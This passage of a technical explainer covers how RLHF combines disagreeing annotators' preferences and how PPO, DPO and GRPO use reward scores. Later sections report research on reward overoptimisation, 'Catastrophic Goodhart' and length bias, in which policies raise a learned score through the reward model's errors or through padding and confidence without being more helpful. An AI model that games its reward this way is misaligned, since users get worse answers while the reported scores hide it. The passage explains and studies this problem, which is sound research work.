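Dong and colleagues add that the number of these conflicts a reward model has to fit depends on how it represents responses internally. If it represents A and C identically, it has to give them the same score, so it doesn't have to fit the whole cycle. A more detailed representation loses less information but exposes more comparisons that no set of scores can fit. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The theory can't fully explain that result. With unlimited data and a flexible enough final layer, more detail should never make the best possible fit worse, because the network can leave the extra detail unused, so limited data seems a more likely cause.

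### Properties that a fair rule might have

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by whether they satisfy certain properties, called axioms. Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency have received most of the attention in RLHF. Pareto optimality requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices between pairs of responses form a ranking, with no cycles, the scores must give the same ranking.

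The 55–45 example violates the second, because the majority ranks the responses A, B, C but the scores put B first. It satisfies the first, as any example would. If everyone prefers B to C, then B does at least as well as C against every other response, so B's average must be higher.

That argument assumes that the reward model can give each response any score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied more restricted reward models, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its numerical features. Even when each annotator's preferences also follow a weighted sum of those features, the best-fitting reward model can violate both properties, and so can give the lower score to a response that every annotator prefers.

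Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use an example with only one annotator to show how a reward model can score a response below one she likes less. With numbers filled in, response X has features (1, 0), Y has (−0.1, 0.1) and Z has (0, 0). The annotator weights the first feature at 0.5 and the second at 1, so she values X at 0.5, Y at 0.05 and Z at 0. The reward model's weights are fitted to her comparisons, but their squares have to add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve X, which differs from the others almost entirely in the first feature, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on that feature. Y then scores about −0.09, below Z's 0, although the annotator prefers Y to Z.

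When there are several annotators, their disagreements limit the weights, so no separate limit is needed. A large gap between two scores produces a high loss whenever an annotator chose the lower-scoring output.

A more flexible reward model doesn't solve the problem in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width. Each proof constructs an unfavourable set of responses for a model of a given size, using as few as three voters. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the kind of network behind real reward models. These results don't establish how often a real reward model contradicts a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy also note that unanimity is rare in a large pool of annotators, but the voters in their paper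 are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a developer may have only a few of these.

Changing the data helps more than changing the model. A comparison between two responses has a direction (which features differ) and a length (how much they differ). If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have the same length, a weighted-sum reward model satisfies Pareto optimality. Even coverage is not enough when the lengths vary. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but may have to give some comparisons more weight or collect new ones to cover all directions evenly.

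The full version of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves that pairwise majority consistency still fails under these ideal conditions. Dong and colleagues nevertheless describe the work as showing that reweighting can secure both properties, and the paper's conference abstract says that "the axiomatic guarantees" are recovered when coverage is even, without making an exception for either.

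Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that majority consistency is always desirable. Suppose 51 per cent of voters care only about one feature and 49 per cent only about another. Majority consistency requires the reward model to follow the first group completely, and to switch completely to the second if two voters in a hundred change sides. A developer may reasonably prefer a compromise between the two groups.

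### How much average welfare can suffer

If the aim is to please users on average, a more direct test is to measure how far a training method falls short of that aim. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

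In their model, each user gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(user chooses x over y) = σ(β × (u(x) − u(y)))

A larger β makes choices more predictable. With β at 5, a user who values one response 0.2 more than the other picks it about 73 per cent of the time, and a user who values it 1 more picks it about 99 per cent of the time. The second user's preference is five times as strong, but her choices are only about twice as far from an even split (49 percentage points against 23).

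Suppose that 70 per cent of users value A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 30 per cent value B at 1 and A at 0. The first group chooses A 73 per cent of the time, and the second almost never does. Overall, users choose A in 51 per cent of comparisons. But A's average utility is 0.14 and B's is 0.30, so a policy that always writes A gives users less than half the average utility of one that always writes B.

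More data of this kind would never reveal the mistake, because a population in which everyone slightly prefers A would produce the same 51 per cent, and A would be the right choice for that population. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user gives only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 in the worst case, or roughly 2.5 when β is 5.

The methods differ in how far they exceed this unavoidable loss. Without a KL penalty, the distortion of RLHF is at least about β and at most on the order of β². When the policy must also stay close to the reference model, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the developer samples the two responses in each pair in a correlated way. Nash learning, which trains the policy to do well against its strongest rival, keeps distortion at about β/2 in all these settings, which is the lowest distortion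 any method can guarantee. In the 55–45 example, it would choose A because A beats every alternative.

These are worst cases, and a method with a poor guarantee may still do well on ordinary data. Haghtalab also co-wrote a partial rebuttal, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, with Oko, Ulichney and others. The paper analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, in which the developer caps extreme scores, and its subtitle calls this method "a decent utilitarian aligner". It focuses on the mismatch between the responses that annotators compared and those that the model wrote before RLHF. Developers can partly control this mismatch, whereas they can't control how strongly users feel.

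### One judge for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it violates almost every basic axiom of social choice. They answer that under mild conditions it doesn't violate them. According to Dong and colleagues, the condition is that a single evaluator judges each pair of responses, and RLHF then satisfies majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, which requires it to choose the response that beats all others.

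This is consistent with the Borda result because the two use different majorities. When one person judges each pair, that person's choice is the majority for the pair. If the recorded choices are A over B, A over C and B over C, A has the most wins, and the scores rank A first, B second and C third, as the recorded choices do. The whole pool of annotators may rank them differently.

In the 55–45 example, suppose the developer draws one annotator at random for each of the three pairs. B always beats C. A beats both B and C about 30 per cent of the time (0.55 × 0.55), so A comes first. B beats A 45 per cent of the time, so B comes first. In the remaining 25 per cent or so of cases, A beats B but loses to C, which makes a cycle. The scores agree with the recorded choices whenever those choices form a ranking, but B comes first more often than A, the response that most people prefer.

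A real dataset has thousands of prompts, and the reward model gives similar scores to similar responses. If it is trained on many prompts like the business-plan one, each with a different judge, its scores have to fit all of them. The pooled rates of 55, 55 and 100 per cent then apply, and B wins again. The result of Xiao and colleagues is therefore reassuring about the fit to isolated pairs, but much less so about what a reward model learns from people who disagree in the same way across many prompts.

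### What Arrow's theorem implies

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions at once. The rule must produce a collective ranking from every possible set of individual rankings, and it must respect unanimous preferences. The collective order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person may dictate the result. The Borda count violates the condition about pairs, as in the example, where removing C reversed the order of A and B.

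In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies the theorem and a related one by Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen proved that a rule which works for all preferences and respects unanimity can guarantee at most one person the right to decide matters of her own. His result depends on people having preferences about one another's affairs. For example, an annotator might want blunt advice for herself and gentle advice for strangers.

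Arrow's theorem implies that no voting rule is perfect, so a developer has to choose among imperfect ones. But its reach is limited, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* calls such impossibility results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, likewise hold that well-known social choice results don't immediately apply to RLHF because the two settings differ.

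The theorem covers rules that use only rankings. A developer who could measure how strongly people feel, on a scale comparable between them, could rank responses by average utility and meet versions of all four demands. RLHF also doesn't have to produce a ranking, because it produces a policy, which can output A some of the time and B the rest.

The theorem also requires a rule that works for every possible set of rankings, but real opinions may be more orderly. If people agree on an order for the responses, such as from bluntest to most tentative, and everyone likes a response less the further it lies from her favourite, majority rule never produces a cycle. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, presents these single-peaked preferences as a way around the impossibility. In the 55–45 example, both groups' preferences are single-peaked when the responses are ordered A, B, C, so majority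 rule produces a ranking without cycles, with A on top. Arrow's theorem therefore does not justify B's victory, which results from using the Borda count when another rule was available.

### Finding out who disagrees

Most remedies for disagreement begin by identifying the types of annotators, and ordinary comparison data are badly suited to that. Raheja and Pochhi, crediting Qin and colleagues, report that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of annotators, but rankings of three or more responses can.

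Pooled pairwise comparisons can look the same for populations with different preferences. Suppose half the people in one population rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second, yet every pair splits 50-50 in both, as it would if people chose at random. Having each person rank all three responses would distinguish the two populations.

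Developers need several judgments that they know came from the same person. They could ask each annotator for a series of pairwise choices and record the annotator's identity with each one. Many datasets leave out the identities. Each of OpenAI's rankings linked several judgments by one person, but splitting such rankings into anonymous pairs removes that link.

### Ways to handle disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. Two responses might have similar average scores, but one would have a wider spread because some people love it and others hate it. The developer could then train the policy to avoid responses whose range extends to low scores. In their experiments, this made chatbots significantly harder to trick into giving harmful answers. A wide spread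 is a useful sign that people disagree, but it doesn't show who prefers what. When the comparisons are anonymous, the estimated spread also depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

Jury learning requires the developer to choose explicitly whose judgments count and by how much. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model to predict whether each annotator would label a comment toxic. The developer specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system predicts the jurors' verdicts and combines them. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14 per cent of the classifications changed. The method requires many labels from people whose backgrounds the developer knows. It also assumes that a model can predict someone's judgment from their past labels and their group, which is risky for groups with few annotators.

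Other methods change the training objective. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024 to stop majority preferences from overriding those of minorities, learns a separate reward model for each group and trains the policy to raise the score of the group that fares worst. In the 55–45 example, this would probably choose B, since 45 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But comparisons determine each group's scores only up to a constant, so the developer has to set a zero point for each group before it's possible to identify which one is worst off. A very small group with unusual tastes could also determine the result for everyone.

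Kim and colleagues instead aim for a policy that reflects groups in proportion to their size. In the example, it would write A 55 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent. A policy cannot be fully proportional and also always choose the response that beats all others, and their method has a setting that trades one against the other. They tested it on recommendation tasks and language models. Proportionality may suit questions on which people hold different legitimate views, but it serves an individual user poorly if they want blunt advice and get gentle advice 45 per cent of the time.

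Personalisation avoids a vote by fitting the output to each user. If a user has shown that she likes bluntness, the model writes A for her and B for someone who prefers it, so neither preference is overridden. This is the most natural answer for differences of style, and it can be as simple as an instruction from the user. It works less well when little is known about her, because a handful of comparisons is weak evidence of what she would choose on a new subject.

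It also doesn't help when a response affects other people. A user may prefer to hear that his friend's plan is hopeless, but the conversation that follows affects the friend too. People who will never see the response may also have good reason to care how the model answers requests for dangerous information or political persuasion. In such cases, the developer needs one policy for everyone and has to choose a rule for combining the views of people who disagree about it.

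## How proximal policy optimisation uses the score

The last step of training receives one number for each response, whatever rule combines the annotators' choices. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the language model so that responses with high numbers become more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) on simulated robots and Atari games, where a policy acts, observes the result and acts again. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes each token as an action, which the policy, here the language model, chooses from the prompt and the text so far.

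### One update, step by step

The policy first writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores the finished responses. The developer's code then deducts the KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r its score, π the policy and π_ref the reference model, which for InstructGPT was the supervised model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

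The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm in the penalty splits into one term per token. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applies the score only at the last token but applies a penalty term at every token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the deduction is β ln 3, or about 0.055 when β is 0.05. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, the term becomes a small bonus. The average of the full logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative.

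A reward of 2 doesn't tell PPO whether to make a response more likely, because almost every response to that prompt might earn 3. PPO therefore compares the reward with a forecast. A second network, the value function V, reads the prompt and an unfinished response and predicts the reward still to come. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs from a copy of the reward model. At each token t, the forecast error is

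δ(t) = R(t) + V(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))

where s(t) is the text before the token and R(t) is the reward at that token. The advantage of a token is the sum of the errors from there to the end, with a factor λ that gives less weight to later ones:

A(t) = δ(t) + λ δ(t+1) + λ² δ(t+2) + …

The general formula also discounts later rewards, but language-model training usually omits this. If λ is 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, and the advantage is the reward that followed minus the forecast. If the gentle response B earns 1.5 after deductions and the value function's forecast at the start was 1.1, the first token has an advantage of 0.4. If λ is 0, only the immediate change counts. A token that begins another paragraph of praise and lowers the forecast from 1.1 to 0.8 has an advantage of −0.3.

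The last step changes the policy's weights. For each token, PPO calculates the ratio ρ between its probability under the new weights and its probability under the weights that wrote the response. It then maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range. Schulman and colleagues suggest setting ε to 0.2, which makes the range 0.8 to 1.2.

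Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of 2. If the new weights raise the probability to 0.15, ρ is 1.5 and the unclipped product is 3.0. The clipped product is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and PPO uses the smaller number, so raising the probability beyond 0.12 does not increase the objective further. If the advantage were −2, the two products would be −3.0 and −2.4, and PPO would use −3.0, so the penalty for raising the probability would not be capped.

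PPO takes several optimisation steps on the same batch before it discards the responses and samples new ones. Without a limit, these repeated steps can wreck the policy. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit. The negative average was mainly due to a very low score on one task. Lambert notes that a developer who takes only one step per batch can omit the clipping. The new and old weights are then the same when the step is calculated, so every ratio is 1.

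### Two different limits

Clipping keeps the policy close to the version that wrote the current batch. The KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model, which never changes. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping, and measured it from the most recent policy. (It did somewhat worse, with 0.74 at best.)

A token whose probability starts at 0.10 and grows by 20 per cent in each round reaches 0.62 after ten rounds without exceeding the clipping range in any of them. Clipping therefore doesn't limit the total change over many rounds. The KL penalty does, because by the tenth round it subtracts β ln 6.2 from the reward each time the policy writes the token. Even within a round, a token's probability can leave the clipping range. Clipping removes any gain in the objective from pushing the probability further,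 but all tokens share the same weights, so updates for other tokens can still move it out of the range.

Developers choose β by trial. Ouyang and colleagues had people rate the responses of models trained with different values. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that a weaker penalty raised scores and moved the policy further from the original. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, and lowered it to 0.0325 for reward models with 70 billion parameters. Smaller reward models did not benefit from the reduction, which fits the view that a policy can be optimised further against a better reward model. Values from different projects are hard to compare, because a β of 0.05 is a much weaker penalty when scores range over hundreds than when they range over hundredths.

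### The policy that training aims at

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, the aim is to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the sums run over all possible responses. Define a policy π* by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the score:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The number Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and putting this into the objective leaves

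J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

Of the three responses to the business-plan prompt, A is blunt, B is gentle and C asks a question first. If annotators prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores are ln 9, ln 3 and 0. In this example, the reference model writes A 20 per cent of the time, B 50 per cent and C 30 per cent.

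| Response | Reference probability | Score | Ideal policy, β = 1 | Ideal policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | ln 9 | 0.50 | 0.970 |
| B | 0.5 | ln 3 | 0.42 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.0002 |

At β = 1, the weights before division by Z are 0.2 × 9, 0.5 × 3 and 0.3 × 1. At β = 0.25, the exponential raises 9 and 3 to the fourth power, so A's weight is 0.2 × 6,561 and B's is 0.5 × 81. The odds of A against B are

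(0.2 / 0.5) × 3^(1/β)

which is 1.2 in the first case and 32 in the second. A preference that one annotator in four did not share has become close to a certainty.

If the reference model wrote A and B equally often, a β of 1 would reproduce the annotators' split, with three As for every B. Any smaller β exaggerates the split. At 0.05, the policy would write 3^(1/β), or about 3.5 billion, As for every B. Real training stops far short of that, and developers often rescale the scores first, but lowering β still favours A more. With no penalty, the ideal policy always writes the response with the highest score, an outcome that Raheja and Pochhi discuss as preference collapse. Elsewhere in their survey, they attribute a loss of variety to penalties that are too strong. The formula implies the opposite, since a very large β returns the policy to the reference model and so preserves that model's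 variety.

A developer should want near-certainty if the annotators who chose B made a mistake, but not if those annotators wanted gentler advice. PPO can't distinguish the two cases, because both give the same score gap.

### What the scores have to mean

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies each weight and Z by the same factor, so the ideal policy does not change. This matters because comparisons do not determine the constant. In PPO training, however, the value function has to learn the constant before subtracting it, so a large shift can still disturb the early updates.

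Stretching the scores changes the policy even if the order stays the same. Multiplying all of them by four has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing β by four, which raises A's share from 50 to 97 per cent in the example. A developer can undo a uniform stretch by adjusting β, but an uneven one is harder to undo. Suppose A's score falls from ln 9 to ln 4, so A still ranks first but leads B by much less. At β = 0.25, A's share drops from 97 to 56 per cent and B's rises from 3 to 44.

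PPO therefore treats score gaps as amounts, although the gaps reflect how often annotators chose one response over another, not how much better they thought it was. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that its PPO runs were quite robust to reward models with very different output ranges. But an overall change of range scales all the gaps together, which is harmless at least when the penalty is small. The result doesn't show that PPO would work with a reward model that ranked responses correctly but got the relative gaps wrong.

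PPO's objective is also an average over prompts. Averaging would do no harm if the policy could learn each answer separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt and trains for a limited time, so improving some answers can limit improvement in others. Removing a typo that 99 per cent of annotators dislike raises the score more than ten times as much as choosing the answer the majority prefers in a 60–40 split between A and C. Common requests also count for more than rare ones, regardless of how much the answers matter.

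Finally, the score comes at the end of the response. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that a reward model trained on full texts provides a reward only for the full text. If B earns a low score because its warning comes too late, PPO has to rely on the value function to work out which paragraph lowered the score. InstructGPT's training also ended each episode after one response. C may be the best start to a conversation, but its benefit depends on the user's reply and on what the model does with it. The annotator has to guess how that would go, and the score reflects only her guess. PPO can handle rewards from later turns, so the single-response assumption comes from how developers set up the task.

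### Mistakes that the policy can find

Developers usually judge a reward model by how many held-out comparisons it predicts correctly. Proximal policy optimisation then trains the policy to get high scores from that model, and users judge the result by whether it helps them. Nathan Lambert and Roberto Calandra call the gaps between these goals objective mismatch. A reward model can become more accurate on held-out comparisons without becoming a better target for training.

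Suppose the reference model writes a bad response, D, once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 5. Annotators would almost never see D, so the mistake would hardly affect the reward model's accuracy. With the other three responses as before, the ideal policy writes D about 0.4 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 97 per cent of the time at β = 0.25. When the scores were correct, that same weaker penalty made the policy choose A reliably.

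InstructGPT's reward model was trained mostly on the supervised models' responses, so it had few examples of what the policy would write later in training. PPO training also made the model worse at some standard language benchmarks, which the score did not measure. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. Annotators liked the resulting responses about as much as before, so their preferences had given little sign of the losses.

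### Overoptimisation with a known standard

Overoptimisation means raising the score past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving. Measuring it with human judges is expensive because each stage of training needs new judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest. Then they optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

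The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers described the fall with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

PPO: gold score = d(a − b log d)

In best-of-n, the developer only selects among n responses, so the policy doesn't change. The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, values chosen for illustration, the best-of-n formula peaks at a gold score of 1 when d is 2 and returns to zero when d is 4. The PPO formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

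The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Larger policies started from a higher score, so they gained less from optimisation, and they overoptimised by about the same amount as smaller ones.

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their PPO runs. When they varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the training early would have done. They caution that this result could depend heavily on other training settings. It is consistent with the poor ratings people gave in Ouyang and colleagues' work when the coefficient was zero, because a policy that stops sooner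 can also avoid the drop in quality that comes from moving too far.

Part of the shortfall is ordinary selection error. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Responses that score 4 points above the mean are then, on average, only 2 points above the mean in true quality. But true quality still rises with the score, so this error can't explain a decline in true quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the proxy's training data, where a feature that used to go with quality, such as length, no longer does.

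Collecting new comparisons during training should help. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k stages and trains a new reward model for each, the PPO formula predicts a gain of b d log k. The team did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage.

As the paper acknowledges, the experiment measures only the difference between a small model and a large one, not the difference between the large model and what people want. The gold and proxy models were also all built on GPT-3, so they may have shared errors that the measurements could not detect. The curves are good evidence that optimising against a learned score can backfire, but they don't establish a safe value of d for a present-day assistant.

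### Later tests of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The PPO formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted them about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

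Gao and colleagues had no clear law for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

A policy that moves further than log M allows can learn nothing more from the comparisons. The proof gives an upper bound on the gain, assuming that the true qualities of responses are independent and normally distributed. It does not predict the fall beyond the peak, which comes from imperfections in the proxy.

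In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. They optimised by best-of-n and by calculating the ideal policy directly on the sampled responses, using the same exponential weights as in the example of A, B and C. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n and noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M.

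An ordinary logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and did slightly better when the labels for that proxy were noisy. The square root did better for the larger proxies. Either way, returns diminish steeply. Under the simple form of the law, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only about 40 per cent.

This result also needs caution because Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt, so the curve may partly reflect the variety of prompts. They also located each peak with the gold model, which a developer does not have. The study involved no PPO training or human labels, so it extends Gao and colleagues' findings to newer models but does not settle what happens when people supply the labels.

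### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that keeping the policy very close to the reference model may not be enough. They write the score as true quality plus an error. The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the scores are heavy-tailed, so that the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ under the reference model. If the policy gives a total probability of 1 per cent to responses that score above 1,000, the average score rises by about 10 or more, for a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead gives 0.001 per cent to responses that score above a million, the average rises by at least as much, but the divergence is only 0.0003. The policy can thus reach a high average with very little divergence while 99.999 per cent of its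 responses are unchanged, and users gain nothing if the extreme scores are all errors.

When the tail is light, the same changes require a large divergence, about 10 for each of the two if the chance of a score above t is e^(−t). Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error and the quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

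To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence from the search 1 per cent of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, with a divergence of more than 13. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

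If reward models are light-tailed, the theorem seems to rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the decline occurs because errors are not independent of quality. In one of their examples, only responses of middling quality have errors, which are zero on average but vary more than quality does. The highest scores then go to middling responses whose errors happen to be large and positive, so strong optimisation does not improve quality.

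The paper shows that such bad policies exist and score highly on the objective. It does not show that PPO would find them, and the authors say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A developer can also cap the scores, which removes the heavy tail. A cap is reasonable for a chat assistant, but it would misrepresent a task with rare, very large gains or losses, such as trading stocks. The paper's broader conclusion that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has is well supported.

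### What DPO and GRPO keep

DPO starts from the ideal policy and runs the formula backwards. A score equals β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for the prompt, and the constant cancels when two scores are subtracted. The developer can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

DPO removes the reward model, the value function, the clipping and the need to sample responses during training, but it still assumes that the gap between two scores measures how much better one response is than the other. With the same 75 per cent preference and reference model, DPO's ideal odds of A against B at β = 0.25 are again 32 to 1. It also still treats each response as a whole.

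Unfamiliar responses are a problem for DPO too, even though it doesn't use a reward model to score them. Raising the probability of the chosen texts also changes the probability of texts that nobody compared, and DPO has no new samples to check them with. According to Raheja and Pochhi, who credit Song and colleagues, DPO needs comparisons that cover every policy it might reach, whereas PPO needs comparisons that cover only the best one. They add that DPO's link to the reference model holds at the ideal solution but doesn't actively restrain the policy during training.

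Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is closer to PPO. It samples new responses and clips the ratio, but has no value function. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each one's advantage as its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that GRPO also adds the KL penalty to the objective as a separate term, whereas PPO implementations usually include it in the reward.

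If one group contains A, B and C with scores ln 9, ln 3 and 0, their advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Multiplying the scores by ten or adding a constant leaves the advantages unchanged, so GRPO drops the assumption that gaps are comparable across prompts. But the relative gaps within a group still matter. If A's score falls to ln 4, the advantages become 0.93, 0.45 and −1.39, and training now pushes B's probability up. A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that, in a group of two, the better response always gets 1 and the worse gets −1, whether they differ by a typo or by a dangerous mistake. Every token in a response also normally shares the same advantage, so GRPO depends even more than PPO on a judgment of the whole response.

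Neither PPO nor GRPO requires the score to come from preferences. For reasoning tasks, *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) trained both with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Two outputs then score differently only when one is correct and the other is not, regardless of which an annotator would prefer. The score doesn't reflect how the model reached the answer, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound proof.

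Published training recipes have combined these methods. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes using DPO instead of PPO. The Tülu 3 project (2024) used DPO on preferences, then PPO on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek's R1 (2025) used GRPO with rule-based rewards for reasoning and kept preference-trained reward models for general requests.

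## Responses that win comparisons without being better

Response B, the long and gentle reply about the friend's business plan, might win a comparison because its advice is better, or because it is longer, sounds confident or takes the user's side. A bias toward these last three features can enter at three steps. Annotators may favour them, the reward model may weight them more heavily than annotators did, and the policy may learn to produce them because they raise the score. Most studies cover only one or two of these steps, so a finding about annotators does not necessarily hold for the trained chatbot.

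### Length and lists

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) followed length through all three steps, using models with 7 billion parameters and three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, annotators compared long answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the answer with more upvotes on a technical forum won. In RLCD, the dataset's makers prompted a model to write a good and a bad reply and labelled them accordingly, without anyone judging the results.

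| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward-model score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |

WebGPT's annotators only slightly preferred longer responses, yet PPO more than doubled response length. Part of this increase could happen even with a perfectly accurate reward model. A win rate of 55.7 per cent for longer responses gives a score gap of 0.23. If the reference model wrote a long and a short version equally often, the ideal policy at a β of 0.05 would write about 98 long ones for every short one. The reward models also gave length more weight than the annotators' choices justified. They could learn little from most comparisons, and their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer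 response.

Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the gain in score from PPO came from length by comparing responses of similar length from before and after training. Under ordinary PPO, 2 per cent of the gain was left on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack. The WebGPT figure is shaky because few responses from before and after training were similar in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15 per cent of the gain on WebGPT was left.

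Singhal and colleagues also tried PPO without a reward model, rewarding responses only for coming close to a target length. On WebGPT this policy beat the supervised model 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary PPO. On RLCD the figures were 64 and 63 per cent. Longer text can't be the whole explanation, because the WebGPT policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens, up from 100, while picking the longest of eight supervised responses gave 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent of the time. The team suspects that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding and so pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers. Language models judged all these comparisons in place of human annotators, and they may favour length themselves.

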